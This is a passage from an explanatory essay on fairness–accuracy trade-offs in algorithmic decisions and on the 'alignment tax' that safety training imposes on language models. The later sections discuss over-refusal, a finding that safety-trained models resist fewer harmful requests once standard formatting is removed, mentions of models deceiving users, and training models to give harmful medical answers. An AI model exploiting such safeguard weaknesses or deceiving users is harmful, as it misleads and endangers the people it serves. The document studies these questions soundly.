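The result is very different if nobody is near the cut-off. Suppose half the applicants have a 0.9 probability of repaying and the other half 0.1. Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 changes no decisions. To reject another 5% of all applicants, the lender has to turn down people with a 90% chance of repaying. Those decisions are right 10% of the time instead of 90%, so accuracy falls by four percentage points, 16 times as much as before.

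A programme with a fixed number of places can also become fairer with little loss of accuracy, because people near the cut-off have similar chances of needing help. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups need help, and a programme with 500 places reaches 150 of them in group A and 100 in group B. Its precision is 50%, and its recall is 15% in group A and 10% in group B. To equalise recall, the programme must reach about 25 fewer people in need in group A and 25 more in group B. If people near the cut-off have about a 40% chance of needing help, this means moving about 62 places from group A to group B. The people who lose a place might have an average probability of 41%, and those who gain one 39%. The programme then reaches about one fewer person in need, and precision falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

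The disparity in this example looks large partly because recall is low. The two rates, 15% and 10%, are only five points apart, so the programme can close the gap by moving an eighth of its places.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, where the cut-off is lower and has to move further to close a gap, and in programmes where the data predict need much less well for one group. In Kansas, however, the adjustment made almost no difference to precision for any number of places they tried.

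### Property taxes in 2,844 counties

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together when a model gets better information. US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value. Smith and colleagues compared these estimates with the sale prices of 26 million homes in 95% of US counties between 2018 and 2023.

The measure of fairness here is tax regressivity, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. At a 1% tax rate, the first owner pays 1.3% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.9%. One standard measure of regressivity is the average ratio of estimate to price, here 1.1, divided by the ratio of total estimates to total prices, here 0.97. The result is 1.14, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive. By another measure, 98% of counties had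 regressive estimates.

In one experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a simple model for each county on three features of each home, such as floor area and year of construction, then added as many as 12 more. In the other, they started from the county's own estimates and added census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education.

| Added information | Counties tested | Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | Both improved | Trade-off |
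|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

With the added home features, accuracy and fairness improved together in more than 99% of the counties where both changed significantly. The other 1,151 counties provide little evidence either way, because a trade-off there could have been too small to detect.

Accuracy and fairness improve together because assessors with little information give similar values to homes that look alike on paper, so they overvalue run-down homes and undervalue renovated ones. Better information moves both estimates towards the true values, which also makes the tax less regressive.

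But greater accuracy does not guarantee greater fairness. Smith and colleagues show that, of two models with the same average error, the more accurate one can be more regressive only if its estimates are less spread out. Appeals can also make the tax more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals usually lower estimates that were too high, so they make the estimates more accurate on average but shift the tax burden towards cheaper homes.

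According to Smith and colleagues, fairness and accuracy often improve together because current practice falls well short of what is achievable on both. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. An office that already used the best data and methods might face a trade-off between the two.

The choice of fairness measure matters too. A perfectly accurate estimate is also perfectly fair under the study's measure and under equal opportunity, but not always under demographic parity. The study also treats sale prices as true values, although racial bias may lower prices in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Adding census data, which did not include race, lowered the average estimate in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black.

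### Choosing between equally accurate models

A developer can sometimes reduce a disparity without new data. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that many models can be equally accurate on the same task and still make different predictions. Small choices during development, such as which features to include or which random numbers to start from, can produce these models.

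Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves 20 people in A and wrongly rejects 20 in B, so it approves 70 people in A and 30 in B. Another model wrongly approves 10 and wrongly rejects 10 in each group, so it approves 50 in both. Each model makes 40 mistakes in 200 decisions, so both are 80% accurate. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model.

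This freedom shrinks as models approach the best possible accuracy. Black and colleagues prove that their predictions must then become more similar, except in cases where either outcome is about equally likely. Real models are usually far enough from that limit to leave a lot of choice. More complex models can differ more from one another because they are more sensitive to random choices in training.

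Model multiplicity matters in US law because a policy can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), describes how courts assess such "disparate impact" in employment, housing and credit:

1. The person suing shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
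3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparity.

An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity could be such an alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for one before they use a model, since they have the data and already compare many models during development.

People can disagree about whether two models are equally accurate, as the lender Upstart and an independent monitor did. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. It tried different combinations of features and training settings and found several models with smaller disparities. Their performance fell within the margin of error of the original model's score, so the monitor considered their performance equivalent. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably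 compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The statistics alone could not settle the dispute, because a difference within the margin of error can still be a real loss.

A reduction in disparity on old data may also disappear on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that someone can almost always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. The rule could memorise the right answers in the first and approve everyone in the second. They conclude that courts need to judge how well an alternative would work on future applicants. They also prove that finding a model with less disparity at a given level of performance can be computationally intractable in the worst case. In their experiments, however, randomly generating alternatives sometimes reduced disparity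 on new data without reducing performance.

Even a large set of equally good models can leave out much fairer ways to allocate places. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital that could enrol 250 of 1,000 patients in a care programme. They compared how many chronic illnesses the selected Black and white patients had. A Black-to-white ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The fairest selection from any of their models had an average ratio of 1.12. A ratio of 0.86 was possible with just as many qualified patients, but finding that selection required knowing who would become ill, so the hospital would need better information to get close to it.

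### Legal limits on group thresholds

Choosing a model with a smaller disparity differs legally from using separate thresholds for each group, because separate thresholds require the decision-maker to consider each person's group. US law bars lenders from considering race, sex or age, according to Black, Raghavan and Barocas. Smith and colleagues explain that a government body that wants to consider race must have strong evidence that a disparity exists, that the body is responsible for it, and that corrective action is justified. Of the four settings that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, only the Kansas programme used thresholds based on race.

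Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies may still compare the racial effects of different models, because the comparison does not make any individual decision depend on race. They acknowledge that training a model to equalise selection rates could raise legal concerns.

Federal agencies have recently reduced the pressure on companies to search for alternatives. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission joined other agencies in no longer enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. Two organisations sued over that change on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), in the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair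 Lending Rules*).

### Fairness methods that make every group worse off

The lender that met the equal opportunity criterion by rejecting more applicants from group A helped nobody in group B. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it tends to happen when developers require equality and otherwise maximise accuracy. Programmes with a fixed number of places largely avoid this, since every place one group loses goes to another.

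Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found an even worse result for image models. They tested a range of existing fairness methods on models that recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The methods narrowed the gap in recall between men and women but lowered accuracy for both groups.

For example, suppose a model recognises 95% of the men who wear glasses and 85% of the women who do. If a fairness method lowers these rates to 80% and 78%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two, but the model works less well for both groups. A model that guessed at random would have no gap.

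Zietlow and colleagues explain that large networks fit their training images so closely that error rates on them are close to zero for every group. Requiring equal error rates on those images therefore changes almost nothing. A gap between groups appears only on new images, because the network generalises better for one group than for another. A method that uses only the training images cannot measure this gap, but it can still narrow it by making the network worse overall.

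The original model was more accurate for both groups, so the accuracy loss in these experiments was avoidable. Zietlow and colleagues instead tried to improve generalisation by adding artificial images, which they made by using an image generator to blend similar photographs. The table shows average results for models trained on 10,000 photographs.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, worse-served group | Gap in recall |
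|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.2 points |
| With artificial images | 89.58% | 85.91% | 24.7 points |

Accuracy rose slightly overall and for the worse-served group, but the gap in recall widened. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the more accurate model. In another test, though, the artificial images lowered recall. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group instead of by the gap.

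Dividing people more finely, by both sex and whether they had the attribute, still produced a trade-off. With 160,000 photographs, adding artificial images of whichever group the model was currently least accurate on raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

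## What safety training costs language models

Developers usually train a language model to be safe after it has learned to write, reason and code. The resulting drop in its general test scores, called the alignment tax, can extend to skills unrelated to safety.

Definitions differ on whether the tax can be zero. Under the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026), the tax is zero if a model's reasoning score stays level or rises after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". This second definition assumes that safety training must reduce performance, which is still an open question. Cooper and Abrams accused fairness researchers of making the same kind of assumption.

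### What the drop in scores misses

The difference between a model's scores with and without safety training may be only partly due to the safety content, because any extra training on a narrow set of examples can make a model forget things. A fair comparison needs a second model given the same amount of training on harmless material, but few studies include one.

The experiments in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* start from versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The results therefore don't include any capability the models lost in that earlier training.

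A model can also lose calibration, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that the training after pretraining severely damages calibration.

Small losses are hard to distinguish from chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

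### InstructGPT and weight averaging

Askell and colleagues were the first to study the tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT scored lower on general tests after it was trained on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing pretraining data into this training, which takes more computing and requires developers to choose how much to include.

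Lin and colleagues (2023) found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The most effective remedy they compared was weight averaging, which sets each parameter to a value between those it had before and after the training.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested versions of both remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all three.

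| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Safety examples | 97.3 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
| Safety and general examples | 71.4 | 58.6 | 67.4 |
| Safety examples, then averaging | 77.3 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Safety examples, with projection | 94.8 | 60.3 | 70.9 |

Averaging recovered two thirds of the loss on IFEval but erased half of the safety gain. Mixing in general examples erased even more of that gain and recovered little of the loss. Neither result shows how much of the loss was removable, because a model with less safety training would also have lost less on IFEval. Hu and colleagues, however, report that averaging produced models that were both more capable and more reliable.

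### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary model on worked solutions. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain's responses include a long chain of reasoning.

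They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
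| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points.

Results for two other reasoning models suggest that much of this loss comes from inadequate data or training. On LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points, yet harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point and reduced harmful answers modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accuracy loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so they resembled the model's own writing.

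The short thoughts in DirectRefusal may have taught the model to reason less on every task. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and accuracy, so length may not explain the loss of accuracy. Training a model on short answers to harmless questions would have helped to settle this. Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but they tested safety training only after reasoning training, not before it.

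### Projecting updates away from general abilities

A model learns in small steps, each of which follows a gradient, the direction of change that most quickly reduces the error on the current examples. A step that improves safety may also change parameters that other tasks depend on. Projection removes the part of the step that would interfere with those tasks.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and general ability depends only on the first parameter. Projection removes the part of the step that would change general ability, leaving (0, 4). General ability stays the same, and safety improves 64% as fast as it would with the full step (16/25). If the safety gradient had been (5, 0), projection would have left nothing, and the model could not have become safer this way.

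Real models have billions of parameters, so *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* estimates the directions to protect from about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers. It updates the estimate regularly because the directions change during training. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and only for the abilities those examples represent.

In the table above, projection kept 94% of the safety gain and recovered almost a third of the loss on IFEval. The paper also reports adding a second stage of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely.

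| Model after both stages | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama, ordinary training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama, with projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, starting model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, with projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

On Qwen, projection removed nearly all of the IFEval loss and slightly improved the StrongReject score, so ordinary training must have caused that loss. But the MMLU score fell further with projection than without it. On Llama, almost ten points of the IFEval loss remained.

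The paper's summary figure makes the improvement look more general than it is. It averages the percentage change from the starting model's score on ten tests, and projection raises this average for Llama from 19.7% to 33.0%. On one of these tests, SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, projection raised the score from 0.28% to 3.28%. Because the starting model scored only 1.90%, that small rise adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole 13.3-point improvement.

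*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related projection in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They report better safety than existing methods with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, coding or instruction following. They needed only 40% of the safety examples in a public dataset.

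### Changing only selected attention heads

A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that determine which earlier words the model uses at each point. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, tried to find the heads where safety training does most harm. They gave each head a conflict score before the training:

conflict = [ (1 − cos a) / 2 ] × e^(G − R)

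Here a is the angle between the head's safety gradient and its gradient for general ability. The first factor is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. G ranks the head from 0 to 1 by how much switching it off changes general accuracy, and R ranks it the same way by the change in refusals.

Suppose the cosine is −0.5 for two heads, so the first factor is 0.75 for both. The first head matters mostly for general ability, with G = 0.9 and R = 0.2, and scores 1.51. The second has the two ranks swapped, with G = 0.2 and R = 0.9, and scores 0.37. Its lower score makes it a better place for safety training.

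Cai and colleagues compared training all the heads with training only a quarter of them. Each cell below gives average accuracy on four general tests, then the average rate of resisting harmful requests on three safety tests.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% / 67.2% | 76.9% / 57.3% | 35.5% / 50.1% |
| All | 36.8% / 90.6% | 49.9% / 88.7% | 26.1% / 73.0% |
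| Random quarter | 57.8% / 94.4% | 70.5% / 78.6% | 30.9% / 66.1% |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0% / 91.8% | 54.8% / 77.3% | 19.3% / 70.2% |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3% / 92.6% | 73.3% / 81.5% | 32.5% / 65.1% |

On Llama, training only the lowest-conflict attention heads reduced the loss of general ability from 29 points to 5 and made the model slightly safer than training all the heads did. Most of the original loss therefore came from the training method. But training a random quarter of the heads worked nearly as well, with a loss of 8 points, so changing fewer heads helped more than choosing the right ones.

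On Qwen and Mistral, training only the lowest-conflict heads gave safety rates seven to eight points lower than training all the heads, although the paper's summary says that skipping high-conflict heads does not compromise safety. Some of the accuracy saved on these models may therefore reflect weaker safety training.

Much of the loss was in mathematics. When Cai and colleagues trained all the heads, Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.4% to 20.8%. In one problem, a lake has 45 frogs and another has 20% fewer. The model with all heads trained gave the total as 66 instead of 81, without writing out the steps. It may still have been able to do the arithmetic but have stopped showing its working, and better training examples could probably fix that.

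Combining head selection with projection reduced Llama's loss in general accuracy to 1.3 points and left the model about as safe as training all the heads did. On Mistral, average general accuracy rose by one point. However, the projection used MMLU questions, and the MMLU score rose most, while the GSM8K score fell by almost six points.

### Choosing what the model learns from

Other work from autumn 2026 also links the damage to general abilities to the training signal. In *EOPSA* (2026), a model learns from a version of itself instructed to refuse. About 80% of the measured difference between the two versions is in about 8% of the tokens (words or parts of words). Much of the rest is stylistic, and learning it distorts general abilities, so the method trains only on the parts that matter for safety.

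*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that safety-trained models rely partly on the standard formatting around a request. Without it, they resist fewer of the same harmful requests. The paper also reports that discouraging such shortcuts preserves reasoning better than standard safety training does. *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. These papers support the view that the loss in reasoning comes from inadequate data or training.

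### Adding alignment data during pretraining

Safety training might do less damage if it started earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on topics the documents had not covered.

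The effect lasted through later training. After all the models received the same further training and a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents.

Average accuracy on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers included the documents throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. The largest losses were 11 points each on ARC Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). Both scores recovered at least partly when the documents were added later.

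This study has a better baseline than most because the compared models have the same design and later training. But each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance. The researchers also point out that the creators of the ordinary pretraining text had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost anything else might lower the scores. In that case, part of the measured loss comes from how the baseline text was tuned. The safety result is also limited because choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

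### Abrupt losses and shifting values

Losses don't always grow steadily with the amount of safety training. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three models with DPO at 13 values of β, which sets the balance between favoring the preferred answers and staying close to the original model. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to change, although in the original derivation of DPO, a higher β puts more weight on staying close.

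Mistral-7B's average score on three logic questions was above zero at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, meaning that the model favoured the correct answers. The score was below zero at 0.009 and at every value outside this range. Near the edges of the range, runs that differed only in their random starting points could end on opposite sides of zero. The training goal can't require the lower score in such cases, because another run with the same goal avoided it. Qwen's scores changed smoothly.

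Some losses also seemed to last. Mistral scored 0.29 on logic after 200 training steps at a β of 0.01, but −0.12 when those steps followed 200 steps at a β of 0.02. However, the second model had twice as much training in total, which might explain its lower score.

Three questions are too few to measure logical ability. At a β of 0.01, one clearly positive score and two negative ones averaged 0.04. Still, the results suggest a risk in choosing models by how well they separate preferred from rejected answers. On LLaMA-2, the versions that did this best tended to have the worst logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91.

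Training can also change a model's values in ways that general tests don't measure. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, steered four language models towards or away from values such as security and power, then measured how ten values changed across thousands of scenarios. Similar changes in the target value could come with different amounts of coordinated change in the others. In one DPO run, one version of a model gained 0.120 on the target with a coordinated change of 0.126, while another version gained 0.109 with a coordinated change of 0.158.

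Chen and Shen count any such movement as a tax, whether it is good or bad. For example, if a model comes to care less about power and also becomes kinder, the tax they measure rises. Their results therefore show side effects but don't establish that the model lost any ability, and they don't clearly support any of the four sources of cost.

### Losses that the policy itself demands

Ordinary safety policies don't forbid solving competition mathematics problems, so a lower AIME score is damage to an unrelated ability. But sometimes the policy forbids the useful answer. Huang and colleagues asked their models for the "f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model found it, but they count any answer as a safety violation, so a model that follows the rule must refuse. A test that rewards the correct word would mark that refusal wrong.

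Suppose a general test has 1,000 questions, a policy forbids answering 20 of them, and the original model gets 90% of both the forbidden and the permitted questions right. A model that follows the policy perfectly and is otherwise unchanged loses 18 correct answers, or 1.8 percentage points. No training method can recover them while the model follows the policy, because the test marks refusals as wrong. Like the accuracy lost to demographic parity, this loss comes from how the task is defined. The company could remove it by changing the policy, or the test's designers could remove it by counting those refusals as correct.

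Huang and colleagues' example also shows the other kind of loss, in which a model becomes less accurate without obeying the rule. After training on SafeChain, the model still didn't refuse, but it no longer found the right word.

A policy can also prevent useful answers when a model can't tell who is asking. Suppose 100 people ask, in the same words, which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and two of them want to hurt someone. The model can't refuse those two without refusing the other 98. Better training doesn't help, but more information about the user might, just as rent history could help a lender. But the policy doesn't require the model to refuse plainly harmless requests, and better training could prevent those refusals.

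*Selective Generalization*, a forum post, reports a consistent trade-off between learning a task and staying aligned. The model was trained to give harmful medical answers, with about 300 examples of good behaviour used to keep it aligned on other subjects. Because the task was a form of misbehaviour, the result is weak evidence about whether safety reduces useful skills.

### Crude methods or shared internal structure

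The best evidence that current methods are simply crude is that small changes have often greatly reduced the loss. Training a random quarter of the attention heads avoided most of the damage to Llama, and projection removed nearly all of Qwen's loss on IFEval. A developer can also protect unrelated abilities by leaving the original model unchanged and adding a separate filter that blocks harmful requests. Every request that passes the filter gets the original answer, so the only loss of ability comes from harmless requests blocked by mistake. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* notes that such filters make a system slower and more complex. They also miss some misbehaviour, such as a model deceiving its user during a harmless task.

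Some loss still usually remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* observes that a slight loss persisted even with methods that reduced the tax. Some of the apparent reductions also came with less safety, as with weight averaging on Llama and head selection on Mistral. The loss may remain because a model uses the same internal features to recognise a harmful request, understand an instruction and solve a problem, so changing one ability disturbs the others. A result from Cai and colleagues fits this explanation. On Mistral, training only the quarter of heads they identified as having the highest conflict damaged general ability more than training all the heads.

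However, shared features would not make the loss intrinsic unless every capable model had to share them. A larger or differently trained network might keep the abilities apart, in which case the loss would come from a limited model class. The remaining losses also differ between models, and Niu and colleagues report none on the abilities they tested. Experiments on reducing these losses mostly used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so we don't know whether the losses shrink with size.

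### Proved limits and estimated frontiers

Several researchers have proved limits for language models, but none of their results gives the least general ability that a safe model must lose.

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) assumes that a model represents safety and general abilities as directions in its internal activity, and defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the directions for general abilities. If the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and general abilities use only the first coordinate, the rate is 0.6², or 0.36. If the safety direction is at a right angle to the ability directions, the rate is zero. Young proves exactly which combinations of safety and ability are possible for a given angle, but the angle could differ from one model to another.

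*The Geometry of Forgetting* gives a formula for the "unavoidable" loss of performance on a new task when a developer must preserve a model's alignment. The formula uses an approximation accurate only for small changes to the current model. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) proves a lower bound on the alignment errors that result from limited human feedback. The bound cannot be reduced with more data, but it does not apply to lost abilities.

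Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, both proved and estimated an attainable frontier. It relates the average reward for a model's answers to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of those answers have moved from the original model's. The best model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting λ controls how strongly the method penalises change. The gain in average reward is then:

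gain = λ × [ KL(new, original) + KL(original, new) ]

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a safe answer, with a reward of 1, or an unsafe one, with a reward of 0. With λ = 1, the best new model gives the safe answer 73.1% of the time. This raises the average reward by 0.231, the sum of the two divergences (0.111 and 0.120). No model that stays as close to the original can gain more reward.

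Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this frontier for a safety task and a summarisation task, using up to 10,000 of the original model's answers to each prompt. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, which means they change the model more than they need to for the reward they gain. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the frontier, but it needs far more computation per request.

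This frontier doesn't measure the alignment tax, because the divergence is only a proxy for lost ability. A model can completely change its answers to dangerous questions and remain just as good at mathematics. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the best model in this theory answers it exactly as the original did. In the theory, a model can change its answers to each question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all questions. No one yet knows how much general ability a network must lose because of this sharing.
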